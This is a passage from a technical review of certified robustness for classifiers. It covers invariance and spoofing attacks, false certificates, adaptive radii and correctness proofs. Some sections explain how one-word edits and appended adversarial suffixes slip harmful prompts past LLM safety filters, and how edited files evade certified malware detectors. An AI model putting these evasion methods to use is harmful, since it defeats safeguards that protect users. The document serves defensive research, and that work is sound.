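The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) measures distance differently. It summarises each file by 2,381 numbers describing such things as byte frequencies, header fields and imported libraries. The certified radius is an ℓ2 distance between these summaries, about 0.23 in the paper's worked example. It is hard to tell which programs lie within that radius. If the numbers are not rescaled, adding one text string raises a count by 1 and puts the file outside. Swapping one web address for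 another of the same length changes the summary very little, so the altered updater could well stay inside. Giri and colleagues plot radii only for malware and don't test certified "benign" labels, so this too is an untested inference.

### Filters for harmful prompts

Companies that run chatbots can put a filter in front of the language model to reject harmful requests. Changing a single word can make a request harmful. "Explain how to detect a forged passport" is reasonable, but replacing "detect" with "make" turns it into a request for help with a crime. A filter certified to keep the label "safe" for the first request under any one-word replacement would have to let both through.

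An attacker who writes the whole prompt can start from any harmless one, and gains if the filter passes the harmful version. But so far, no certified radius has been large enough to contain a second prompt.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certified both labels of a small classifier that sorts online comments into toxic and safe. The classifier turns each word into a list of 32 numbers, u, and reads the words in order, updating an internal state x by the rule

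x(new) = A x(old) + B u,

where A and B are matrices fitted in training. The certificate covers every change of at most δ to each number of every word. Thapliyal computes it with interval bounds, which are exact here because the classifier has no ReLU or similar functions.

Errors can build up from word to word. Let a be the largest row sum of the absolute values in A. If a is below 1, each step shrinks the existing interval before the next word widens it, and the width settles at a limit proportional to δ/(1 − a). Otherwise, the interval can keep growing with the length of the comment. A penalty in training reduced a from 1.091 to 0.999, which raised the share of correctly labelled comments with a certificate at δ = 0.0001 from 41 to 59 percent. With the penalty, the share was 58.8 percent for toxic comments and 59.3 percent for safe ones, though the toxic percentages are consistent with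 a set of only 34 comments.

But δ = 0.0001 is smaller than the change a typical one-letter typo makes to the numbers that represent a word, so the certified balls at that radius probably contain no other text, let alone a comment with the opposite label. The radius reaches the closest synonyms at about 0.001, where the classifier certified 11.8 percent of toxic and 27.3 percent of safe comments. It clearly overlaps the range of synonyms only at about 0.005, and the certified share had already fallen to 12.7 percent overall at 0.002.

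A larger radius might not be an improvement, because a ball that includes most synonyms may also include antonyms, as it may with SAFER. Thapliyal's proof also covers only the comment classifier, not the paper's separate detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. The paper doesn't test an invariance attack on either system.

### Three objections

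The harm from these attacks comes from how people use the certificate, even though its proof still holds. If a virus scanner skips its slower checks on files certified "benign", an attacker who edits a certified program gets past those checks as well. If the scanner runs them anyway, the invariance attack has defeated only one layer of the defence. Even then, an attacker with a published certificate doesn't need to test the edit on the detector.

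Another reply, that the radius was too large, is largely right for MNIST at 0.4, though training at smaller radii also did some harm. For malware, there doesn't seem to be a single correct radius.

Some attackers use metamorphic engines, which are programs that rewrite a file's instructions without changing what it does, and at least one published attack makes millions of byte edits. But reversing a single test may be enough to make a backup program delete the files it should keep. Any radius large enough to cover a metamorphic engine's rewriting also covers the reversed test, while a radius of a few bytes protects against almost no real attack. Huang and colleagues' method can also count edited machine instructions instead of bytes, but reversing the test is still only one edit.

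The most serious objection is that an attacker with this much freedom has easier ways to fool the classifier. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks on their detector without limiting the number of edits, and four of them made changes well outside the certified radius. The detector also mislabelled 3.5 percent of ordinary test files, so an attacker with many programs to choose from could use one it already gets wrong. Huang and colleagues' detector reads only the first 2 MB of a file, as does a second version of Giri and colleagues' detector, so nothing beyond that point can affect the label. Someone attacking a prompt filter can rewrite the whole prompt.

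For photographs and prompts, where certified radii are small, this objection seems right at present. It is weaker for malware, where an attacker can easily edit 60 bytes. A defender can also try to fix the weaknesses behind the easier routes, by reading longer files or making fewer errors. But certifying a larger radius for benign files lets an invariance attacker make larger edits without changing the prediction.

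### When the certificate itself is false

All three objections assume that the certificates are true. Some attacks exploit false certificates, and the attacker then needs only an ordinary sensitivity attack within the reported radius. Engineers can repair these failures, but the repairs don't stop invariance attacks or spoofing, which work against true certificates.

#### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, search this gap for inputs that change the label. The attacker needs access to both the network and the certifier. They find the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary, move almost exactly as far as the certificate allows, and try many neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits.

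On an ordinary MNIST network, a verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 attacked images, or 15.83 percent. For a second verifier, β-CROWN, the rate was 2.6 percent on a very small network, and for randomized smoothing it reached 21.11 percent. These figures count an attack as successful if its computed size is within the radius, but rounding can make the computed size too small. The researchers applied a strict test that rules out this error to simpler linear classifiers, but not to the neural networks. On the linear classifiers, the highest success rate fell from 23.24 to 0.16 percent.

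Attackers usually gain little in practice, because one who can change a label just inside the radius could almost always change it just outside. In one MNIST example, the error in the radius was in the thirteenth decimal place. The error can be much larger for models with extreme values, so subtracting a small safety margin is not a sound fix. Jin and colleagues instead compute each step with an interval wide enough to contain the exact result, and report the lower end of the final interval as the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

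#### Errors in the certifier's code

The flawed program that reported 98.42 percent of MNIST test digits as correct and certified is a more serious case. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) produced that figure by repeatedly halving the weights in an ordinary network's second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network behaves as before, but the program miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of the layer with tiny weights. It then certified digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, and the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of them. Someone could use this trick to publish a fragile model with an excellent robustness score.

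The program's second error was to certify, at any radius, every input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a boundary. An attacker who knows the network can search for one. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check a proof about the code itself. The replacement uses exact fractions, so it also avoids rounding errors in its own calculations.

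#### A formula without its theorem

Giri and colleagues compute the radius of their malware certificates with the formula for randomized smoothing, whose proof requires Gaussian noise on every input number. Their method instead sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features, and they don't prove that the formula still holds.

The formula's guarantee can fail. Suppose a detector answers "malicious" whenever one number in a file is below 5, and a file has the value 4.99. About 72 percent of the copies keep exactly 4.99, 20 percent have zero instead, and noise puts half of the remaining 8 percent below 5. The file gets about 96 percent of the votes for "malicious". With 50 copies and the paper's noise level of 0.3, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. But raising the number by only 0.02, to 5.01, switches the 72 percent to "benign"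 and changes the label. The paper's main classifier is made of decision trees, which use thresholds like this one.

#### Combining certified models

Combining models whose certificates are all true can also produce a false certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a cascade, where a defender puts certified models in a fixed order and uses the label of the first one that can certify its answer. Suppose the first model can't certify its label at input x, and the second certifies "cat". The cascade answers "cat" and reports a certificate. At an input x' within the certified radius, the first model may certify "dog", so the cascade answers "dog". Both models' certificates still hold, but the cascade's certificate at x is false.

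On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, one cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 96.33 percent. An attack changed the label on 88.71 percent of the digits counted in this figure and reduced the cascade's accuracy to 11.17 percent. The best single model in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54 percent. The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on 3 to 18 percent of the certified images. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model, but their results show this for only 7 of 15 cascades, all 7 on MNIST.

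They also give a sound way to combine models by voting. The ensemble certifies the winning label only if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Models with a certificate can't change their votes within the radius, so the winner stays ahead even if every uncertified model switches to the same rival. In a constructed example, three models that are each correct and certified on half of the inputs form an ensemble that is correct and certified on 75 percent. The researchers found such gains hard to achieve on real image collections, because the models have to differ and still agree on enough inputs.

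## Can the certified region be kept inside one true class?

A certified radius larger than the class-change distance ε*(x) guarantees that an invariance attack exists, so a defender could certify each input only out to a radius smaller than ε*(x). But nobody knows ε*(x) for real images, and certifying a smaller radius doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

In the example on a line, suppose the defender who uses the threshold at 0.3 reports a radius of 0.25 at −0.3 instead of 0.6. The certificate is true, and its ball lies entirely in class A. But an attacker who moves the item to 0.1 still gets the label A for a class B input. The smaller radius only keeps the attacker from knowing in advance that the move will work. To stop the attack, the classifier has to switch labels at the true boundary, so the limit on the radius has to affect training as well. Even limiting the radius in training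 may not be enough, since training at small radii also did some harm on MNIST.

### A distance that matches the true labels

An aligned distance always puts inputs of the same class closer than inputs of another class. With such a distance, one fixed rule would be enough for all inputs. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored example. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits and stores ten labelled images, one of each digit. When a new image of a 3 arrives, alignment makes the stored 3 the closest, because it is in the same class and the other nine images aren't. The same holds for every digit, so the classifier is never wrong. In the other direction, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance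 by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

The lemma rules out a shortcut, but it asks for more than a defender needs. With an aligned distance, a ball could contain all of a class and nothing else. To avoid a guaranteed invariance error, the ball only has to exclude the other classes:

r(x) < ε*(x).

With ordinary distance, a radius of 0.25 meets this condition at −0.3, and a radius of zero meets it everywhere. The condition needs only a lower bound on ε*. Finding ε* exactly everywhere would mean finding the boundaries between the classes, which is again the whole classification problem.

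The drawback is that the certificate does not cover harmless changes larger than r(x), such as the imperceptible noise on the goldfinch photograph, so a sensitivity attack of that size may succeed. The proposals below are meant to reduce this drawback by varying the radius, the shape of the region or what the certificate guarantees.

### Radii that follow the data

Chowdhury and Urner argue that the radius should depend on how far apart the classes are near each input. In their example, the points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. The left pair is only 0.2 apart, so a single radius for all four points can't exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 achieves that radius, but it also runs only 0.1 above the lower point on the right, where a margin of 0.55 is possible.

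Their rule gives each training item x a radius of

c × (distance from x to the nearest item with a different label),

with c at most ½ so that balls with different labels never overlap. With c = ½, the radii in the example are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The training loss counts an item as an error unless the classifier gives the correct label throughout its ball. Checking a whole ball is expensive, so they sample random points from it, and they also add such points to the training data.

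They prove that, with this addition, a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rate still falls to zero as the data grow, provided every input has one definite label. The number of examples the proof requires contains the factor 3^d × d^(d/2), where d is the number of input dimensions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, this factor exceeds 10^1500, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any real image collection. The final version of the work is *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022).

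The regions can be larger than balls. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) give each naturally occurring input x a region containing every point that is closer to x than to any natural input of another class. Their ideal classifier labels natural inputs as accurately as possible and gives every other point the label of the nearest natural input. They prove that it is constant on each of these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions at every input. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal as the training set grows, provided the number of voting neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the training set's size. With fewer neighbours, it can fail to do so even when its ordinary accuracy converges to the best possible.

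Both proposals measure the distance to other data, whereas ε* is the distance to other true classes. On the line, the clean items are 1.2 apart, so Chowdhury and Urner's rule with c = ½ gives the item at −0.3 a radius of 0.6, twice its ε*. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's ideal classifier is the nearest-class rule, which puts the threshold at 0.3 instead of 0. It is still accurate by their theorem's definition, which covers only natural inputs, because none of those lie between 0 and 0.3.

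MNIST has the same problem. With the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, the rule would assign every test digit an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.4, and most hand-made changes of that size turned the image into a different digit.

For c = ½, the rule keeps the ball inside one true class only if the nearest item with a different label is less than 2ε*(x) away. A smaller c relaxes this requirement, but choosing c again requires knowing ε*. The alternative is to collect items near the boundary. If the altered input 0.1 were added to the data on the line with its correct label B, the radius at −0.3 would fall to 0.2, which is safe. Adaptive radii would therefore benefit from human-labelled invariance attacks like those Rauter and colleagues used for training.

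### Noise levels that follow the input

Randomized smoothing can vary the certified radius by changing the noise level σ, because the radius is proportional to σ. A small σ keeps accuracy high where classes are close together, and a large σ allows larger radii elsewhere. But the proof of the certificate assumes that σ stays the same when the input is altered. If the defender picks σ separately for each input, the altered input may get a different σ, and the certificate then doesn't cover the classifier's prediction on it. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of this problem.

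Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that several earlier methods contained this mistake and that their certificates had no valid proof. They also calculated how much σ can vary. If the winning label has 99.9 percent of the votes at x, then on CIFAR-10 the vote share at x can't certify any point where σ is less than 0.953 times its value at x, however close that point is. The limit is 0.908 for MNIST and 0.994 for ImageNet.

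The limits are so strict because of how noise behaves in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.5, the distance from the original to its noisy copies averages about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Reducing σ by 5 percent lowers the average to about 26.3, a drop of four standard deviations. The two sets of copies hardly overlap, even though both are centered on the same image, so a base classifier could label almost all of one set "cat" and almost all of the other "dog".

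Súkeník and colleagues then built a sound method in which σ changes by at most about 1 or 2 percent per unit of distance. At 1 percent, σ can't double even between the two most different images that CIFAR-10's format allows. The method certified more images than fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally fewer at 0.5, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to vary σ much more by using two smoothed classifiers. The first selects σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, based on the input. Because this classifier is smoothed, it has a radius within which its choice of σ stays the same. The second labels the input using that σ and has its own radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant and the standard proof applies. The chances of error in the two stages add up, and certification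 takes about 60 percent longer than with fixed noise.

On ImageNet, this method certified 48.0 percent of images correctly at radius 1.0, compared with 41.0 percent for the best earlier method with varying noise. But a classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 52.4 percent, and it also did better at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.5. At radius 2.0, the fixed classifier certified no images and the new method certified 17.0 percent, so the new method's benefit is that one system covers all these radii.

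This method doesn't help against invariance attacks because the first classifier learns to pick, for each training image, the σ that gives the largest certified radius, with no upper limit. The same design could instead pick a small σ wherever another true class is close, but someone would first have to tell the classifier where the classes are close. Even then, a smaller certificate wouldn't make the label change at the true boundary.

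### Perceptual distances

LPIPS is a distance that agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than ℓp distances, which compare images pixel by pixel. It feeds both images through a fixed neural network, rescales the network's internal responses at each position to a standard length, and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets of responses.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, produced what they believe are the first certificates for LPIPS. Their classifier stores several prototypes for each class, which it learns in training, and gives an input the label of the closest one. The basic certificate needs only the triangle inequality. If an attacker moves the input by r, its distance to its own class's nearest prototype grows by at most r, and its distance to any rival prototype shrinks by at most r. The label is therefore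 constant within

R = (distance to nearest rival prototype − distance to nearest own prototype) / 2.

The rescaled responses always lie on spheres and are never negative. They used these constraints to exclude many points that no image could reach, which enlarged the radius.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 80.3 percent of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 40.5 percent. An earlier network, adversarially trained against LPIPS changes, classified 71.6 percent of images correctly when they were clean and 9.8 percent under attack.

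By the lemma, an aligned distance would allow 100 percent accuracy with one stored example per class. LPIPS reached 80.3 percent with learned prototypes, which suggests that it is not fully aligned. Pixel attacks show this more clearly. The classifier's accuracy fell to 49 percent under ℓ∞ changes of 1/255, to 2 percent at 4/255 and to 0 at 8/255, so the attacks at 8/255 succeeded even on certified images. Since the certificates are true, the attacks must have moved these images out of their LPIPS balls. LPIPS therefore treats some changes of 8/255 as large, although people see the same class in most images after such changes.

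This is the sensitivity failure that the one-sided condition permits. It is an open question whether the LPIPS balls also contain images of other classes, because Voráček and Hein did not ask people to label images from inside them.

### Regions shaped by the data

Pal and colleagues, who showed how little of the input space clean data fill, also proved a condition under which a robust classifier exists. If almost all the data of each class lie in a set of their own, and almost none lie within 2ε of another class's set, then there is a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε. It returns a class on everything within ε of that class's set, apart from small overlaps.

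To build such a classifier, Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies near a linear subspace, a flat, low-dimensional surface through the origin. Photographs of one face under different lighting roughly fit this description. The certified region is a polyhedron whose faces depend on selected training items. On MNIST, the polyhedron and randomized smoothing each certify some changes that the other doesn't, so the researchers combined the two.

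*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the idea to attackers who change a few pixels, using box-shaped regions. These classifiers are hard to train on anything more complicated than MNIST and similar small images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the idea with explicit formulas for the sets that contain each class, based on bell-shaped clusters in a pretrained network's internal representations.

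Certified regions that stay close to the data should contain fewer inputs of other classes than the regions of a classifier that divides up the whole space. But like adaptive radii, these regions depend only on the clean data. If the data include no digit that looks like both a 3 and an 8, they can't determine which side of a region's edge such a digit belongs on.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) estimates the directions in which the data vary around x and stretches the smoothing ball into an ellipsoid along them. This makes sense if those directions correspond to changes in lighting or pose, but they can also lead to another class, and stretching the region may then bring it closer to that class. A region whose shape depends on x also raises the soundness problem that Súkeník and colleagues found when the noise level depends on x.

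In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the region from pairs of images that show the same content before and after a change, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. They use these pairs to train a generator that takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a code, and returns an altered image. The region around x consists of all the generator's outputs for x when the code's norm is at most a set limit, and the defender certifies the label over these codes.

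If both images in every training pair have the same true label, the learned region is more likely than any ℓp ball to lie inside one class. But the generator may still produce images unlike any in its training pairs, and no proof shows that these keep their class. The certificate also doesn't cover changes that the generator can't produce. For example, a generator that only changes lighting can't produce GhostCert's altered regions.

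### Certifying only the dangerous label

In malware detection and prompt filtering, a certificate for "benign" helps an attacker who edits a harmless item into a harmful one. A defender can avoid this by certifying only "harmful" predictions.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) designed a classifier for this purpose in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. It computes features φ(x) from the input and then a score g(φ(x)), and it answers "harmful" if the score is above zero. The function g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and never dips below any of its tangents. The tangent at one input therefore gives a lower bound on the score everywhere else. If the features have Lipschitz constant L, the label "harmful" is constant within

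R = g(φ(x)) / (L × steepness of g at φ(x)).

With one feature u, L = 1 and the score g(u) = u² − 1, the classifier answers "harmful" when u is above 1 or below −1. At u = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, which gives a radius of 0.75, while the actual distance to the boundary is 1. At u = 0, the label is "benign", and the tangent gives no certificate, because a lower bound on the score can't show that the score stays below zero.

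Randomized smoothing can favour one label too, as Huang and colleagues did for malware by moving the voting threshold. Suppose a smoothed classifier answers "harmful" when more than a share t of the noisy copies get that label. The rule that Φ⁻¹(vote share) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ then gives a harmful input with vote share p a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

With σ = 0.5 and t = 0.5, an input with 99 percent of votes for either "harmful" or "benign" has a radius of 1.16. Lowering t to 0.1 raises the harmful input's radius to 1.80 and reduces the benign input's to 0.52. The designer can therefore use t to control how large an edit the "benign" certificate covers. The drawback of the lower t is that the classifier labels an input harmful even when only slightly more than a tenth of its copies receive "harmful" votes.

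#### Filters that check shortened prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies only the "harmful" label for prompts. Attackers often append a string of odd-looking words that makes a safety filter miss a harmful request. Erase-and-check, the paper's defence, removes the last word, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker appended at most d words to a request that the filter flags on its own, one of these versions is exactly that request, so the defence rejects the prompt.

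This also guarantees that if the system accepts a prompt it receives, the filter passed the original request, provided that the attacker only appended words and stayed within the limit. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who replaces a word.

It also adds false alarms. For example, "Explain how to make a forged passport easier for officers to spot" is a harmless request, but without its last five words it becomes a request for help with forgery.

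#### Which errors remain

The one-word edit described earlier changes a request about detecting a forged passport into a request to make one. If the filter certifies only "harmful", it may accept or reject the edited request. The attacker is no longer guaranteed that the filter will accept it, and has to test the edit.

If the filter certifies "harmful" for the edited request under any one-word replacement, it must reject the original. The ball still crosses a true boundary and so forces an error, but one-sided certification lets the defender choose which side the error falls on. Wrongly rejecting a question usually does less harm than giving an answer that helps a forger, though someone who runs a help desk for border police might disagree.

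If the system never certifies "benign", an attacker also can't spoof a certificate for that label. But the attacker may still get a harmful item labeled "benign" by altering it beyond its certified radius, and most users act on the label.

### Certificates for chosen pairs or groups of classes

With more than two classes, a defender can choose which changes of label to rule out. Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a road sign the scores 3.0 for "stop", 2.9 for "yield" and 1.0 for "speed limit". By the Lipschitz formula, the label is certain to stay "stop" only within a radius of 0.07, because "stop" leads "yield" by only 0.1. If the defender only needs to know that the label won't become "speed limit", the relevant lead is 2.0 and the radius is 1.41. In cost-sensitive certification, which works this way, the designer lists how harmful each confusion would be, and training enlarges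 the radii for the worst ones.

This also makes the condition on the radius easier to meet. A certificate that excludes "speed limit" forces an error only if its ball contains a real speed limit sign, so the radius for each excluded class has to stay below the distance to that class, rather than the distance to the nearest other class. A designer can therefore allow larger radii between classes that are farther apart.

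Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, certify groups of labels. They guarantee that the set of k highest-scoring labels stays the same throughout the ball, though the order within it may change. For the road sign and k = 2, the radius depends on the gap between second and third place. That gap is 1.9, which gives a radius of 1.34 for the group of "stop" and "yield". In a stricter version, the designer lists groups of similar classes in advance, and the labels must all belong to one of these groups.

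A group certificate doesn't force an error when the true class changes within the group. The altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' examples went from 8 to 3, from 3 to 5, and from 1 to 7 or 4. Certificates for the groups {3, 5, 8} and {1, 4, 7} would allow the classifier to get all of these right. But "a 3, a 5 or an 8" is not much use to someone reading a cheque, and a sensitivity attack can still switch the label within the group.

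The method suits cases where similar classes are easy and safe to confuse, such as two breeds of dog. It doesn't suit prompts, because a harmless prompt and a harmful one may differ by only one word but have very different consequences. A list of similar classes also wouldn't have helped with the goldfinch, because it wouldn't group goldfinches with pineapples.

### Which attacks each proposal stops

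The table leaves out radius-guided search, which remains possible under all the proposals.

| Proposal | Guaranteed invariance errors | Certificate spoofing | Forced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of half the distance to other-class data | Removed only where that distance is below 2ε*(x) | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Noise level chosen for each input | Not removed; training favours the largest radius | Needs a larger change where radii grow | Need a larger change where radii grow |
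| LPIPS distance | Unknown | Not stopped; small pixel changes still alter the label | Not stopped |
| Regions shaped by clean data | Removed only if the data show where the class changes | Not stopped outside the region | Not stopped |
| Regions learned from pairs of images | Removed if all the generator's outputs keep their class | Not stopped for other kinds of change | Not stopped for other kinds of change |
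| Certificates for "harmful" only | Removed for harmful edits of benign items, but not for benign edits of harmful ones | No "benign" certificate to spoof, but the wrong label is still possible | Not stopped |
| Certificates for chosen pairs of classes | Removed for confusions that the certificate allows | Not stopped beyond the radius | Harder where only an allowed confusion is close |
| Certificates for groups of classes | Removed for changes within the group | Not stopped for labels outside the group | Harder where only a class from the same group is close |

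## Can a certificate show that the label is right?

A defender can prove that a label is right only if they know the right label for every input the proof covers. No formula gives the right label for most photographs. But if the defender can simulate exactly how the inputs arise, they know the true label of every simulated input, because each simulation starts from a known situation. Yang and Rinard (2019) used this approach in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* to produce what they describe as the first proof that a network's output is correct, within a stated error, for every input of interest.

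### Proofs about a world that someone can simulate

The simulated world is a straight road with painted lines and a camera at a fixed height. The camera can be up to 40 units (about 2 metres) to either side of the centreline and can turn up to 60 degrees either way. A network takes a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image and estimates the camera's offset and angle. Calculating the image from the offset and angle takes only simple geometry, but the network has to infer the offset and angle from the image.

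The method, called Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the camera positions into small cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.
2. Write down the range of right answers in each cell, which is given by the cell's edges.
3. Calculate how dark and how bright each pixel can get as the camera moves through the cell. These ranges form a box that contains every image from the cell.
4. Use a robustness verifier to bound the network's output over the whole box.
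5. Compare the range of outputs with the range of right answers.

For example, if a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output over the box lies between 9.5 and 10.8, the error is at most 0.8.

The proof covered 960,000 cells and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It showed that the network's offset is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or 16 percent of the range, and its angle never by more than 7.13 degrees. For 99 percent of positions, the offset error is below 2.65 units. The worst-case bounds can't be improved much, because the network made errors of 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees on sampled images.

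Yang and Rinard also describe a version for classifiers, but they tested only the position estimates. A cell passes if all its situations have the same true class and the lowest possible score of that class is above the highest possible score of every other class. In the earlier example on a line, the threshold at 0.3 has perfect certified accuracy at radius 0.5. If someone who knows the true rule divides the line into cells of width 0.1, the three cells between 0 and 0.3 fail, because the right answer there is B and the classifier answers A. An invariance attack exploits these same errors. A cell that contains a true boundary fails even for a perfect classifier, so the cells near boundaries have to be small.

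The guarantee covers only images that the camera could have taken, and an attacker who edits pixels can produce others. For example, the sky in the simulated images is always black, so brightening it moves the image outside every box. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether the camera could have taken a given image, but it is easy to check whether the image lies in a box, and a defender could reject any that doesn't. An altered image inside a box gets an answer close to the right one for some nearby image the camera could have taken, which may not be the image the attacker started from.

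Each feature that can vary multiplies the number of cells. If the camera's height could take 100 values, the proof would need 96 million cells and, at the same speed, about 1,500 hours. A photograph of a dog varies with breed, pose, lighting, background and much else, and nobody has a formula that generates every possible photograph from these features.

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022), on landing aircraft by camera, describes the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to its images as a central challenge. Because runways have a known shape, the paper could derive this model from geometry. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) used such a model in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* to design networks with certified limits on their position errors. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extended the approach in *Correct-by-Construction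 Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* to other flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs, and to scenes that also contain other objects. The guarantee holds only if the whole sign is in view, image noise stays within a set limit, and no two clearly different camera positions produce the same image.

Future proofs may not need such simple scenes. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds every image that a camera could take as it moves through a detailed three-dimensional model made of many blurred blobs, but only for scenes that someone has modelled. A trained image generator could replace the geometry, but the proof would then hold only for the generator's images, as with the learned regions of Wong and Kolter.

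### Proofs that the output changes when it should

Without a model of the world, a defender might still prove that a network responds to certain changes. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, measure how far apart two inputs can be while the network gives both the same output. Within a chosen region, they solve

maximise ‖x − y‖ subject to f(x) = f(y).

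Treating each ReLU unit as a switch that is either on or off lets a standard solver search all the combinations and find the true maximum distance between two inputs in a region that have the same output. If that maximum is zero, every change within the region affects the output. In a small random network with one input variable, no two inputs within 0.322 of −1 have the same output, and no other input within 0.553 of −1 has the same output as −1 itself.

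*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) described excessive constancy, where large changes to the input barely affect the output, as the mirror image of adversarial examples.

Cui and colleagues' networks had at most three inputs and predicted numbers, and they left classifiers to future work. Their condition would also be wrong for a classifier, which should give the same label to every image of a 3. A certificate for a classifier therefore has to specify which changes should matter. Let K(x) be a set of inputs known to have the same true class as x, and D(x) a set known to have a different one. A two-sided certificate would prove that

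- f(x') = f(x) for every x' in K(x);
- f(x') ≠ f(x) for every x' in D(x).

For the item at −0.3 on the line and changes of up to 0.5, K(x) runs from −0.8 to 0, and D(x) contains everything above 0 up to 0.2. The threshold at 0 meets both conditions. The threshold at 0.3 meets the first but fails the second, because it assigns A to everything in D(x). A second, larger radius couldn't replace D(x), because class A continues indefinitely to the left, so some inputs at every distance should keep their label. With more than two classes, even this certificate would allow the label to change to another wrong one.

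Methods that work backwards from a network's outputs to bound its inputs could help prove the second condition. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) start from a set of outputs and compute a region certain to contain every input that leads to them. If the region for the label "8" contains nothing from D(x), no input in D(x) gets that label. In some settings, their regions were more than 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones. *PREMAP* (2024) and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also compute inner regions, in which every input leads to the chosen outputs. These could prove the first condition.

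The computation is a serious obstacle. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a large logical puzzle. They therefore accept regions that are right with high probability. The larger obstacle is supplying D(x), which for images again requires knowing where the true class changes. Nobody appears to have built a complete two-sided certificate for a classifier.

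#### A partial version for text

The closest attempt checks a text classifier for one kind of insensitivity. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, deleting words from the first sentence raised the network's confidence in its answer from 86.4 to 91.9 percent. For a fifth of the test items in SNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs, an attacker could delete at least 78 percent of the first sentence's words without lowering the confidence.

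Welbl and colleagues required that no deletion of words make the network more confident in its original label. A 14-word sentence has more than 16,000 possible deletions, so they used interval bounds to cover all of them at once. After training designed for this requirement, they could verify 18.4 percent of the SNLI test items, compared with 2.8 percent after ordinary training.

The requirement is deliberately weak because removing a filler word should change little, while removing "not" can reverse the meaning. The test therefore never requires a new label, and a network that passes it could still assign the same label after a word is replaced with its antonym.

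*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) has the user specify which features of an input can change and how. The paper recommends repeating the test with several specifications when experts disagree. The same would be sensible for D(x), since people often disagree about altered images.

### Proofs of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

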